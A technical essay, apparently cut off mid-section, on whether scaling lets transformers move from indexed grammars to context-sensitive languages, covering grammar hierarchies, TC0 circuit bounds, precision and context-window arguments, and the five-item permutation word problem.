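# Can scaling take transformers from indexed grammars to context-sensitive computation?

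## Grammar classes, machine memory and the meanings of scaling

A formal language is a set of strings over a fixed alphabet, such as all strings of n a's followed by n b's. Linguists and computer scientists classify these languages by the grammars that generate them, and each class corresponds to a kind of machine with a particular kind of memory. The transformer, the neural network architecture inside nearly every large language model, can also act as such a machine by taking in a string and outputting yes or no. We can therefore ask which classes transformers can handle, and whether more parameters and training data move them from one class to the next.

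The classes that matter most for this question are the indexed languages and, above them, the context-sensitive languages. Nobody has established that today's models can handle indexed grammars, or that they need only grow to reach context-sensitive ones. The answer depends on what each class requires of a machine and on which of a transformer's several sizes is growing, two things that the word "scale" tends to blur.

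### From no memory to an unlimited tape

A program recognises a language if it correctly decides, for every string of any length, whether the string belongs to the language. A program that is right on every string up to length 100 but wrong on some string of length 101 does not recognise the language, even if its test scores are high.

The regular languages are the simplest class. A finite automaton recognises them by reading the string once from left to right, tracking only which of a fixed number of states it is in. It needs just two states to tell whether a string holds an even number of b's, but no finite automaton can recognise aⁿbⁿ. If an automaton has k states, then among the k + 1 runs of a's of length 0 to k, two runs of different lengths i and j must leave it in the same state. It will therefore either accept or reject both i a's followed by i b's and j a's followed by i b's, although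 only the first string is in the language.

Context-free grammars can generate aⁿbⁿ. A grammar is a set of rewriting rules that starts from one symbol and replaces symbols until only letters of the alphabet remain. In a context-free grammar, each rule replaces a single symbol regardless of its neighbours. To generate aⁿbⁿ, the rule S → aSb adds an a before the S and a b after it each time it is applied, and S → ab replaces the last S. The corresponding machine, a pushdown automaton, has a stack, a memory in which only the top item is accessible. It pushes a marker for each a and pops one for each b. This method fails on aⁿbⁿcⁿ because checking the b's removes the markers needed to check the c's, and no other way of using a single stack works.

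Human syntax also seems to require slightly more than a stack. By 1985 Riny Huybregts and Stuart Shieber had pointed to subordinate clauses in Dutch and Swiss German where a run of nouns comes before a run of verbs, and the first noun belongs with the first verb, the second with the second, and so on. A stack returns items in reverse order, so it would pair the first noun with the last verb. Aravind Joshi proposed the term "mildly context-sensitive" for grammars just strong enough to handle such patterns. They allow a limited amount of crossing, a program can parse them in polynomial time, and their languages have constant growth, meaning that each string is longer than the next shorter one by at most a fixed amount. Linguists never settled on a formal definition, and several formalisms carry the label. One of them, the linear indexed grammar, generates both aⁿbⁿcⁿ and the copy language ww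 (any string followed by itself).

The next class is the indexed grammars, which Alfred Aho introduced in 1968. An indexed grammar is a context-free grammar whose symbols each carry a stack of markers, and rewriting a symbol copies its stack to all the symbols that replace it. Aho's matching machine, the nested stack automaton, can move down into its stack, create a new stack there, work on it, then destroy it and continue with the old one.

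Context-sensitive grammars allow a rule to depend on neighbouring symbols. An equivalent definition requires that no rule make the string shorter. A machine can therefore start from the finished string and undo the derivation step by step without ever storing anything longer than the input, so a writable tape as long as the input is enough. A Turing machine with such a tape is called a linear-bounded automaton. Unlike a stack, the tape lets the machine return to any cell and overwrite it as often as it likes. The machine may also guess, and it accepts if some sequence of guesses succeeds. Whether guessing lets it recognise more languages is an old open question, so theorists use a separate name, deterministic context-sensitive, for the languages it can recognise without guessing.

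Turing machines with an unlimited tape recognise the recursively enumerable languages. "Recognise" has a weaker meaning here, because the machine accepts every string in the language but may run forever on a string outside it.

| Class | Machine | Memory | A language that first appears at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | finite automaton | none beyond its states | strings with an even number of b's |
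| Context-free | pushdown automaton | one stack | aⁿbⁿ |
| Mildly context-sensitive (linear indexed) | embedded pushdown automaton | a restricted stack of stacks | aⁿbⁿcⁿ, ww |
| Indexed | nested stack automaton | stacks inside stacks | a^(2^n), www |
| Context-sensitive | linear-bounded automaton | a writable tape as long as the input | (abⁿ)ⁿ, that is, n blocks with n b's in each |
| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine | an unlimited tape | descriptions of programs that halt |

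### An indexed derivation, step by step

The strings of a's whose length is a power of two (a, aa, aaaa, aaaaaaaa and so on) form an indexed language. Five rules generate it:

- S → T[g]
- T → T[f]
- T → A
- A[f] → AA
- A[g] → a

Square brackets hold the stack of markers, top marker first. The rule S → T[g] puts a g at the bottom of the stack. T → T[f] pushes one f and can apply any number of times. T → A changes the symbol and leaves the stack as it is. A[f] → AA removes an f from the top and replaces the A with two A's, each with a copy of the remaining markers. A[g] → a removes the g and writes the letter a.

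To get a⁸, push f three times:

```
S
⇒ T[g]
⇒ T[fg]
⇒ T[ffg]
⇒ T[fffg]
⇒ A[fffg]
⇒ A[ffg] A[ffg]
⇒ A[fg] A[fg] A[fg] A[fg]                        (2 steps)
⇒ A[g] A[g] A[g] A[g] A[g] A[g] A[g] A[g]        (4 steps)
⇒ a a a a a a a a                                (8 steps)
```

That is twenty rule applications in all. With n copies of f, the same rules produce exactly 2^n letters, because an A cannot become a letter until it has used up every f.

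Copying the stack to both A's forces all the branches to double the same number of times, although no branch communicates with any other after the split. Without the markers, the rules would be A → AA and A → a, and the grammar would generate every non-empty string of a's, since any A could stop doubling at any point. If only one of the two A's inherits the stack, as in a linear indexed grammar, and an A with an empty stack becomes a letter, then each f adds one letter instead of doubling the string, and three f's give four a's. No linear indexed grammar can generate exactly the strings of a's whose lengths are powers of two, because linear indexed languages have constant growth and the gaps between powers of two keep widening.

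An indexed grammar can copy strings as well as counts. To generate www, it pushes the letters of w onto a stack as markers, splits one symbol into three, and has each of the three spell out its own copy. After the split, the branches cannot exchange information or rewrite what they inherited. Robert Gilman showed in the 1990s that (abⁿ)ⁿ, where the number of blocks must equal the number of b's in each block, is not an indexed language. A linear-bounded automaton can easily recognize it by crossing off symbols and going back over them.

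### Circuits, time and space

The grammar classes describe what kind of memory a machine needs, but they reveal little about how long the computation takes or how much of it can run in parallel. Parallelism matters a great deal for transformers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of what these models can recognise, argues that circuits are a better yardstick than the grammar hierarchy. A grammar or automaton works through a string one symbolic step at a time, whereas a transformer processes all positions in parallel through a fixed number of layers, much as a circuit passes bits through layers of gates.

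A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so handling inputs of every length requires a family of circuits, one for each length n. Circuit complexity measures how the size and depth of these circuits grow with n. The rest of the scale measures the time or memory that Turing machines use.

- TC0 holds the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, where a gate may take any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half its inputs are 1, which lets the circuit count. The same circuits without majority gates define the smaller class AC0.
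- NC1 allows depth proportional to the logarithm of n, with at most two inputs per gate. For a million symbols the logarithm is about 20. NC1 contains every regular language.
- L is what a Turing machine can decide with a read-only input and a work tape of only logarithmic length, enough for a fixed number of counters or pointers into the input.
- P is what a Turing machine can decide in polynomial time. Every context-free language is in P.
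- NP holds the problems whose solutions are easy to check, whether or not they are easy to find. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, uses the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody has a method much faster than trying all groups of 300, but a proposed group takes moments to verify.
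- PSPACE is what a Turing machine can decide with polynomial memory and no limit on time. Every context-sensitive language is in PSPACE, and some are as hard as anything in it.

In this order each class contains the one before:

AC0 ⊆ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE

Most of the inclusions have short proofs. A logarithmic tape has only polynomially many possible contents, so a machine in L either stops within polynomial time or repeats itself forever. An NP problem fits in PSPACE because a machine can try the candidate solutions one at a time and reuse the space. Proofs that one class is strictly larger than another are much rarer. Majority is in TC0 but not in AC0, so those two classes differ. From TC0 upwards, nobody has proved that any two neighbouring classes in the chain differ. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that even whether TC0 = P is still open. If the two were equal, constant-depth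 circuits could compute everything that is computable in polynomial time.

Mathematics has moved quickly in 2026, so this needs rechecking. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts that solve 372 open problems, and one of them proves that randomness adds no power to logarithmic-space computation (L = RL = BPL). That result merges classes, so surprises need not come only from separations. None of the theory titles in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the release, separates two classes in the chain above, and Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, judged that nothing in the release brought P versus NP closer to resolution. In November Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply numbers. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this leaves P versus NP open because algebraic circuits may be much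 weaker than ordinary ones, and the proof offers no technique for proving limits on general computation. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off, while Fortnow's December post advises readers not to expect one soon.

With logarithmic precision and a fixed number of layers, a transformer's single pass stays inside TC0, which is contained in L. By the space hierarchy theorem, linear space can decide languages that logarithmic space cannot, so some context-sensitive languages are out of reach of a single pass, however the open conjectures are resolved. There is no such guarantee for the regular, context-free and indexed classes, where the negative results are conditional, of the form "unless TC0 = NC1".

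The grammar and complexity scales also order languages differently. At least one regular language is as hard as any problem in NC1, and so probably too hard for TC0. The language a^(2^n) needs nested stacks on the grammar scale, but a recogniser need not retrace the derivation. It can just count the letters and check that the count is a power of two. Success on a few languages from a class is therefore very weak evidence about the rest of the class.

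### What a transformer does, and what can grow

A transformer first turns each token (a character or a fragment of text) into a vector that encodes the token and its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings information to each position from the others. The model computes a score for each pair of positions, turns the scores into weights that add up to one for each position, and adds the resulting weighted mixture to that position's vector. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes its answer from the vector at the final position. A recogniser outputs accept or reject, while a language model outputs the next token, appends it to the text and runs again. Language models also mask the attention so that each position draws only on itself and earlier positions.

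"Scaling" such a model can mean at least six things.

Depth is the number of layers. Each layer needs the output of the one below it, so depth limits how many steps a single pass can carry out in sequence. Going from 40 layers to 80 doubles that limit, but 80 is still a constant. The theoretical limits change only when depth grows with the length of the input.

Width is the size of the vector at each position, and it limits how much the model can hold there. Increasing width does little to expand the class of languages the model can recognize. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that with logarithmic precision, a single pass has exactly the power of TC0, even when width grows polynomially with input length.

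Precision is the number of bits in each stored number. If that number is constant, attention cannot spread evenly over a long input of n tokens, because a weight of 1/n rounds to zero once n is large enough. The model is then limited to computations in AC0. Theorists usually assume a number of bits proportional to log n, which is enough to count positions.

None of these theorems involves training data. More data cannot enlarge the set of functions that an architecture can express, but it can change which of those functions training finds. Even if some set of weights recognises a language, training may never find it.

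The context window is how many of the most recent tokens the model can read at once. Kolaitis and Sengupta omit input length from their list of a transformer's parameters because they assume the model, like a finite automaton, can take strings of any length. They give 256,000 tokens as an example of a real limit.

The last quantity is the length of the model's chain of thought, the tokens it writes and rereads before it answers. The model remains in TC0 if it writes a logarithmic number of tokens, but with a polynomial number and an idealised form of attention it recognises exactly the languages in P.

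Of the six, only depth, width and precision describe the network itself, and a parameter count reflects only depth and width. Someone who says that a model "scaled" from one class to another could mean any of the six.

### One model or a family of models

In the theorems about growing depth, precision or windows, no single transformer handles inputs of every length. If a construction needs more precision for longer inputs, for example, each length needs a different transformer, just as each length needs a different circuit in a circuit family. Cui, Wei and He argue in *Position* (ICML 2026) that much of the literature on "Turing-complete" transformers overlooks this difference. They reviewed the well-known constructions and found that all the proofs that scale the model let the window grow with the input or the computation, and only two keep precision constant.

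They draw a comparison with a result about circuits that John Savage proved in 1972. If a Turing machine decides a language in time T(n), then for every n there is a circuit of size about T(n)² that decides it on inputs of length n. Nobody concludes from this that a circuit is a universal computer, because each circuit handles only one input length and it takes the whole family to decide the language. If the circuits in a family need have nothing in common, one can even build the correct answers for each length into the corresponding circuit and so "recognise" sets that no program can decide. For that reason Kolaitis and Sengupta, like most theorists, consider only uniform families, where one simple procedure constructs every circuit.

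Cui and colleagues describe the other case, a fixed model, as a system with three parts: a transformer with fixed weights, fixed precision and a window of N tokens; a rule for picking the next token; and a context manager, which selects what goes into the window once the text no longer fits. The context manager determines the system's computational class.

A manager that summarises replaces the contents of the window with a short summary whenever the window fills up, then reads more input. Some coding assistants handle long sessions in roughly this way. At any moment the system holds at most N tokens from a finite vocabulary, and it never returns to input it has already summarised. Its memory is therefore constant, so a finite automaton can simulate it, and it recognises only regular languages. It cannot check whether a string has the form x#x for x of arbitrary length, or whether a binary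 sum of arbitrary length is correct.

Another kind of manager appends the model's output to the end of a long string. At each step, the model reads the first N tokens, and the manager deletes the first token and adds the model's new one at the far end. The model can therefore pass over the whole string as many times as it needs, changing it as it goes. Cui and colleagues show that such systems, even with a window of two tokens, have exactly the power of a deterministic Turing machine with a tape whose length is linear in the input, which gives the deterministic context-sensitive languages. The simulation of a linear-bounded automaton in written steps relies on the same kind of loop. If the model may emit two tokens per step, or read and write an external memory, the system can become Turing-complete.

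Moving from the summarising system to the appending system therefore raises the class from regular to deterministic context-sensitive, and this difference does not depend on the size of the network. I should not overstate the contrast with families, though.

The appending system also needs storage that grows with the input, but it keeps that storage in the string outside the window, while a family of models keeps it inside. A window that grows with the input is a much stronger assumption than logarithmic precision, since no deployed model has one. Logarithmic precision requires one extra bit each time the input doubles in length, and 32 bits can number more than four billion positions.

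When a company scales up by replacing a model with a larger one, it moves one step along a family of models, but the new model is still a fixed model. A theorem about the family shows how quickly the models must grow to handle longer strings, but not that any one of them has entered a new class.

### Why a finite window does not settle the matter

Strictly speaking, a real transformer with a fixed context window and no other memory can recognize only regular languages. If the whole input must fit in the window, the model can receive only finitely many strings, and every finite set of strings is a regular language. If the window slides along the input, its contents are the system's state. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 256,000, there are about 10^1,280,000 possible full windows. Because this number is finite, the system is a finite automaton.

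The same argument applies to a laptop, whose memory is also finite, yet nobody treats a laptop as a finite automaton when asking whether it can sort a list. It is more useful to ask how much memory a machine needs as the input gets longer, which differs between languages even at lengths far below the machine's limit. A one-way automaton that checks whether the number of b's is even needs two states at every length. To check aⁿbⁿ for n up to m, it needs a number of states roughly proportional to m. To check x#x for binary strings x of length m, its state must record all of x when it reaches the # sign, which takes at least 2^m states, or over a billion at m = 30.

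Cui and colleagues also argue that the number of states in the automaton that imitates a summarising system can grow exponentially with the memory needed to run the model. A larger model can therefore handle more complicated regular languages while remaining inside the regular class. Its first failure can then come at longer strings, perhaps far longer than anything a user would type, and on a benchmark with short strings this would look like a new ability. To tell whether the model has gained a new ability or only fails later, an experimenter has to test length generalisation, which means checking whether the model stays correct on strings longer than any in its training data, and record which of its resources had to grow.

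## Counting languages and a hard indexed language

If transformers matched the indexed level of the grammar hierarchy, they would recognise every indexed language and nothing outside that class. Two languages are enough to test this. The first, (abⁿ)ⁿ, is not indexed, but a shallow circuit can check it by counting. The second has a short indexed grammar, but recognising it is as hard as any problem in NP. We need the proof that a single transformer pass stays within TC0 to relate either language to what transformers can recognise. The same proof shows which kinds of scaling leave that limit unchanged.

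### How a transformer becomes a circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved the bound by converting a transformer into a circuit, layer by layer. Suppose the input has length m and the model stores each number in a constant multiple of log m bits. The vector at each position has a fixed number of entries, so it fits in c log m bits for some constant c. It therefore has at most m^c possible values, which is polynomial in m, and a circuit can compute any function of it by lookup. One AND gate detects each possible value, and OR gates assemble the output bits. Including the NOT gates at the bottom, the lookup has depth three, however complicated the function is.

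The circuit then goes through the transformer's own steps:

1. It turns each token and its position into a vector. This is a lookup, of depth 3.
2. For every pair of positions it computes an attention score from the two vectors, again by lookup. All m² lookups run side by side.
3. For each position it adds up the m scores, to get the total that will make the weights sum to one. Lookup fails here, because m numbers together have far too many possible values, but majority gates can add m numbers in constant depth. Call that depth s.
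4. It divides each score by the total and multiplies the result by the other position's vector (depth 3).
5. It adds the m weighted vectors (depth s).
6. It applies the feed-forward network at each position (depth 3).

Steps 2 to 6 make up one layer and have depth 9 + 2s, so a model with L layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2s)L. For 40 layers, that is 363 + 80s. The depth doesn't depend on the length of the input, but the number of gates grows polynomially with it.

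Training changes the weights, which determine the contents of the lookup tables but not the circuit's depth. A wider model has larger tables, but they stay polynomial in size for any fixed width. If the width grows with m, the tables become too big, and the circuit must instead multiply and add the vectors' individual entries. Majority gates can also do this in constant depth, so even a model with polynomial width stays in TC0.

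The proof assumes so little about the transformer that it holds for any attention function, provided the numbers stay short. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) extends the bound to numbers with polynomially many bits, which Chiang concedes is far more precision than anyone could compute with in practice.

The construction still has to yield a uniform family, in which one simple procedure generates all the circuits. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) describes how the later proofs achieve this. They use subroutines that determine, in time proportional to log m, what type a node in the transformer's computation has and which nodes it connects to. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) then translates the circuits into logic, showing that any language these transformers recognise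 can be defined in first-order logic with an extra quantifier for "at least half of the positions". For example, the language aⁿbⁿ consists of the strings where at least half the positions hold an a, at least half hold a b, and no b comes before an a.

Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any architecture as easy to parallelise as the transformer may face a similar limit. If they are right, the parallelism that makes training at very large scale affordable also limits what a model can compute in each pass.

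### Fewer bits and harder attention

The bound is tighter if the number of bits stays constant. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, give an example in a floating-point format with three significant bits, which cannot represent 9, so 8 + 1 rounds to 8. A running count of a's in this format stops at 8, even if the string has more. Larger formats raise the limit but don't remove it. Counting by ones stops at 256 in bfloat16, a sixteen-bit format common in AI hardware, and at 16,777,216 in ordinary 32-bit floats.

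Ahvonen and colleagues work out exactly how this limits an encoder–decoder transformer, the original design in which one stack of layers processes the input and another produces the output. They assume fixed floating-point numbers and no position codes. Whether such a model accepts a string depends only on how often each token occurs, counted up to some cap, so it can check for exactly five a's but not for more a's than b's. Letting it write tokens before it accepts doesn't expand what it can recognize, and an output that never ends eventually repeats in a loop.

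Constant-precision transformers with position codes and width that may grow polynomially recognize exactly the languages in AC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that these transformers stay in AC0 even when they write a logarithmic number of tokens.

In the strictest version of hard attention, each head copies from the single position with the highest score instead of taking a weighted mixture. No step adds m numbers, so the circuit needs no majority gates, even with unlimited precision. With one head per layer, a vector depends on at most two input positions after the first layer and 2^L after L layers. Since 2^L is a constant, the vector has only polynomially many possible values, and the circuit can again use lookup. These models therefore stay inside AC0. A milder version averages over all positions that tie for the highest score. Averaging requires counting, and with logarithmic precision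 the upper bound is again TC0.

### Counting past the indexed class

A single stack is not enough to recognize the language aⁿbⁿcⁿ, but a transformer with logarithmic precision can recognize it at every length with two layers and no stack. In the first layer, each position attends to the token before it and sets a flag if the pair is out of order, such as ba or ac. In the second layer, the last position attends evenly to the whole string, which gives it the shares of a's, b's, c's and flagged positions. For aabbcc, each letter's share is one third and the flagged share is zero. The model accepts if the three letter shares are equal and no position is flagged. In a string of length m, two unequal shares differ by at least 1/m, so a number of bits proportional to log m is enough to tell them apart.

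This language is still mildly context-sensitive, and so well inside the indexed class. The language (abⁿ)ⁿ is not indexed. In 1973, Takeshi Hayashi extended the pumping lemma, the standard tool for showing that a language is not context-free, to indexed grammars. Robert Gilman's shrinking lemma of 1996 is easier to apply. In its simplest form, it states that every indexed language has a constant k such that we can cut any long enough string in the language into at most k non-empty pieces so that, whichever piece we choose to keep, we can delete one or more of the others and still have a string in the language.

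Suppose (abⁿ)ⁿ were indexed, and take a string with n larger than k. It has n a's but at most k pieces, so some piece contains two a's and all n b's between them. If we keep that piece and delete some of the others, the shorter string still has a block of exactly n b's, so it can belong to the language only if it has n such blocks. It would then be the original string, which is impossible because we deleted part of it, so (abⁿ)ⁿ is not indexed.

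No indexed grammar generates this language, yet checking whether a string belongs to it takes only arithmetic. The string abbbabbbabbb has three a's, so n should be 3. There should be no b's before the first a, three before the second, six before the third, and nine in the whole string.

| | First a (position 1) | Second a (position 5) | Third a (position 9) | End of string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
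| a's so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| b's so far | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| b's required | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

In general, if the string has n a's, the k-th a must come after exactly (k − 1)n b's, and there must be n² b's in total. These conditions fix the length of every block of b's. The string abbbabbabbbb also has three a's and nine b's, so a check that only compared totals would accept it, but its third a comes after five b's instead of six.

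A circuit can make all these checks at once. A majority gate with some inputs fixed to 0 or 1 tests whether at least k of the remaining inputs are 1, and the fixed inputs can be chosen to give any k. With one such gate for each position i and each k, the circuit counts the a's among the first i symbols, and a second set of gates counts the b's. This takes about m² gates per letter. The required number of b's is a function of two short numbers, so the circuit looks it up. A final AND gate tests whether the checks pass at every position. The depth does not depend on m, so the language is in TC0.

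The language is easier than that, because a string of (abⁿ)ⁿ has length n(n + 1), so there is at most one string to accept at each length. The circuit for length 12 can be a single AND gate that compares the input with abbbabbbabbb, with NOT gates on three of its inputs, and a simple procedure can write down the circuit for every length. The language is therefore in AC0, and so is aⁿbⁿcⁿ, for the same reason.

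Even transformers with the strictest hard attention can recognise this language. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, they recognise every language that first-order logic can define using arbitrary yes-or-no facts about a position's number. If those facts may depend on the length of the string, one of them can mark the positions where an a belongs, and the model only has to compare the marks with the letters. I don't find this very impressive, since the position codes do all the arithmetic. Without position codes, the decoder version of the same model recognises only a subclass of the regular languages, so it cannot recognise aⁿbⁿ.

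The language (abⁿ)ⁿ is a poor test of counting, despite its rank in the hierarchy. A better test is the language of strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in any order. It contains many strings at each length divisible by three, and no AC0 circuit family can recognise it, whereas TC0 circuits can by counting the letters.

### An indexed grammar for satisfiable formulas

The mismatch is much worse for the transformer in the other direction. William Rounds showed in 1973 that some indexed languages are NP-complete, so a fast way to recognise any one of them would give a fast way to solve every problem in NP. A small grammar shows how the copied stacks make this possible.

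Satisfiability is the standard NP-complete problem. Its input is a list of clauses, such as "x₁ or not x₂" and "x₂ or x₃", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. We can write each clause as a row with one symbol per variable: + if the variable appears, − if its negation appears, and 0 if neither does. With # between rows, the two clauses become +−0#0++. The following rules generate exactly the tables that some assignment satisfies:

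- S → T[g]
- T → T[t] or T[f]
- T → C
- C → D#C or D
- D[t] → +E, and D[f] → −E
- D[t] and D[f] → +D, −D or 0D
- E[t] and E[f] → +E, −E or 0E
- E[g] → the empty string

T builds a stack that holds one truth value, t or f, for each variable. C then splits off the clauses and gives each a copy of the stack. D writes a clause that has no true entry yet, and it can turn into E only by writing an entry that agrees with the assignment. E writes the rest of the row freely. Only E has a rule for the bottom marker g, so a row without a true entry can never finish. If x₁ and x₂ are true and x₃ is false, the derivation from C runs:

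```
C[ttfg]
⇒ D[ttfg] # C[ttfg]
⇒ D[ttfg] # D[ttfg]
⇒ +E[tfg] # D[ttfg]
⇒ +−0 # D[ttfg]            (3 steps)
⇒ +−0 # 0D[tfg]
⇒ +−0 # 0+E[fg]
⇒ +−0 # 0++                (2 steps)
```

The table +#− has no derivation because it requires x₁ to be both true and false, and both rows inherit the same stack. In a linear indexed grammar, only one row could inherit the stack, so the rows would no longer have to use the same assignment.

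Generating these tables is easy because the grammar fixes the assignment before it produces any symbols. A recogniser receives only the finished table and must determine whether a satisfying assignment exists. If a log-precision transformer could do this in a single pass for tables of every size, then satisfiability would be in TC0, and so would the rest of NP. TC0, NC1, L, P and NP would then all be equal, which is a much bigger collapse than P = NP alone. A polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability would not imply that a constant number of layers could run it.

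Nobody has ruled the collapse out, however. Lance Fortnow's December post on Computational Complexity illustrates the difficulty by noting that a proof of P ≠ NP would have to show that every possible set of neural network weights fails on a problem like finding large groups of mutual friends. For constant-depth circuits with majority gates, the known lower bounds are very weak. *TC0 wires*, an August 2026 entry in an online list of open problems, gives the best known bound for parity (whether a string has an odd number of 1s). A circuit of depth d needs at least about n^(1 + 2.41^(−d)) wires on n inputs. At depth 10 that is n^1.00015, barely more than one wire per input.

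Even respectable conjectures in this area can turn out to be false. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that satisfiability with three variables per clause takes exponential time. The refutation does not yield a polynomial-time algorithm, but Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he lowered his odds of P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after it, then raised them to 96% when VP ≠ VNP was proved. I would give the transformer result at least those odds, since it needs only the weaker assumption that TC0 ≠ NP.

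A large model can still handle small tables. With three variables there are eight assignments, and a single pass could test all eight in parallel. But each extra variable doubles the number of assignments, so with ten times the hardware, a model that works this way could handle only about three more variables. Cleverer methods would handle more on the same hardware.

### Rhee's argument from left context

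Rhee (2025), in *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, reaches the far more generous conclusion that transformers generate the context-sensitive languages, at least approximately. In a left context-sensitive grammar, every rule has the form αA → αR, which means that the symbol A may become R when the string α stands immediately to its left. Rhee treats the text in the context window as α and the state of the network as a symbol A at the end of it. Predicting a token τ then amounts to applying the rule αA → ατA′, where A′ is the network's next state. Rhee combines this with a theorem that Martti Penttonen proved in 1974, that every context-sensitive language has a left context-sensitive grammar.

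Penttonen's theorem is correct, but it concerns what left context-sensitive grammars can do as a class. Rhee's first step shows at most that a transformer's output resembles a derivation in some such grammar. Reaching the conclusion would require showing that transformers can imitate every such grammar, which Rhee does not attempt.

A finite automaton shows the gap in Rhee's reasoning. When it generates text, it writes a letter τ and moves from a state A to a state A′. This is the rule A → τA′, which is left context-sensitive with an empty α. If Rhee's reasoning worked, even a two-state automaton would be a generator of context-sensitive languages. Rhee remarks that the grammars in question "exhibit behaviors akin to regular grammars", but this understates the resemblance, because they generate only regular languages. Each grammar has finitely many rules, so its left contexts have some maximum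 length k. In Rhee's derivations, only the symbol at the right-hand end is ever left to rewrite, and the letters before it never change. The next step therefore depends only on that symbol and the last k letters, which a finite automaton can track. Penttonen's grammars get their power from repeatedly rewriting symbols throughout the string, much as a linear-bounded automaton rewrites its tape.

Rhee could reply that the symbols are "dynamic", with a new one at each time step and contexts as long as the text. But then the list of rules is infinite, and with a separate rule for every string, such a list can generate any set, including sets that no program can decide. Rhee also calls the updates of the context window "pseudo derivations", because they do not follow the rules of a grammar, and omits the formal proof.

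A further argument shows that the strong form of the claim cannot be repaired for log-precision models. Suppose a transformer writes strings one letter at a time, with no scratch work, and discards every letter whose probability falls below some cutoff. Suppose also that it can produce exactly the strings of some language. We can recognise that language by giving the model a finished string and checking that it would have allowed each letter in turn, and then the end of the string. A masked transformer computes its predictions for all positions at once, so this check takes one pass and a final AND gate, which puts the language in TC0. Some context-sensitive languages are outside TC0, whether or not P equals NP, so no such transformer generates them.

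That leaves the weaker reading, in which transformers only approximate context-sensitive languages. Rhee gives no measure of error for this, so it is hard to say what would count against it. The argument also doesn't involve the number of layers or parameters. It applies to a one-layer model as well as to the largest one in use, so it cannot support the idea that scale moves a transformer up from the indexed class.

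### What "beyond indexed" can mean

In a single pass, a log-precision transformer can recognise the simple language (abⁿ)ⁿ, which no indexed grammar generates. But unless TC0 = NP, it cannot recognise every indexed language, so transformers of this kind are neither strictly more nor strictly less powerful than indexed grammars. They also cannot recognise every context-sensitive language, and this result needs no unproven assumption.

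This makes it misleading to describe a single pass as climbing from one grammar class to the next. Circuit complexity orders languages differently from the grammar hierarchy, so a model can get (abⁿ)ⁿ right and still fail on a regular language or a table of clauses. To get outside TC0, a model must pass longer inputs through more layers or write more intermediate tokens before it answers.

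## Tracking permutations with more depth, more width or recurrence

A standard way to test whether extra layers help is to make a model follow five items through a list of swaps. Theorists call this the word problem for permutations of five items. Suppose the items start in the order ABCDE and each step swaps the contents of two places:

| Step | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| start | ABCDE |
| swap places 1 and 2 | BACDE |
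| swap places 2 and 3 | BCADE |
| swap places 1 and 5 | ECADB |
| swap places 3 and 4 | ECDAB |

A person can do this by remembering the current order and updating it after each swap. The sequence of swaps matters, since reversing the first two would give CABDE after two steps instead of BCADE. A model therefore can't find the answer by counting how often each swap occurs, although counting was enough to check (abⁿ)ⁿ.

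The task becomes a formal language if the alphabet is the ten possible swaps and the accepted strings are those that return every item to its starting place. Five items have 120 possible orders, so a finite automaton with 120 states recognises this language, which makes it regular. Even so, a transformer of fixed depth probably cannot recognise it in a single pass.

### Why five items are enough

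David Barrington showed in 1986 that the word problem for permutations of five items is complete for NC1. A very simple procedure can translate any problem in NC1 into a list of such permutations, so a method for tracking five items through the list would solve every problem in NC1.

The translation relies on a trick that makes a list of permutations behave like an AND gate. Let R rotate the items in the first three places, moving the first item to place 2, the second to place 3 and the third to place 1. Let S do the same for places 3, 4 and 5. Now apply R, then S, then undo R, then undo S:

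```
ABCDE → CABDE → CAEBD → AECBD → AEBDC
```

The items from places 2, 3 and 5 have rotated, and the other two are back where they started. If we leave out R and its undoing, S and its undoing cancel and the order doesn't change. Likewise, R and its undoing cancel if we leave out the S steps. So if we include the R steps only when one input bit is 1 and the S steps only when another is 1, the final order changes only when both bits are 1.

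The result is also a rotation of three items, so it can replace R or S in a longer list, which puts one gate inside another. Adding a rotation to the end of a list gives NOT. Each level of gates makes the list about four times longer. An NC1 circuit has logarithmically many levels, so the whole list has polynomial length.

The trick needs five items. With four, the permutations cancel after at most three levels of nesting, whatever the bits are. Constant-depth circuits with majority gates can track four items through any number of swaps.

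A single pass of a log-precision transformer stays in TC0, so it can solve the five-item problem only if TC0 = NC1. Most complexity theorists think these classes differ, but *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) notes that strong lower bounds are missing even for threshold circuits of depth three. In the November post, Aaronson reports new lower bounds for matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform. He had expected the matrix multiplication bound to be about as hard to prove as P ≠ NP. The post does not mention a separation of TC0 from NC1.

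### Combining permutations in pairs

A model that can use more layers for longer lists can solve the problem quickly, because it can start on the second half of the list without needing the result of the first half. In the example above, the first two swaps together move the first item to place 3 and the next two items one place to the left. The last two swaps exchange the items in places 1 and 5 and those in places 3 and 4. The model can work out both effects at the same time and then combine them.

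With eight permutations, the first round combines neighbours into four products, the second round leaves two, and the third leaves one. In general, n permutations need log₂ n rounds, rounded up.

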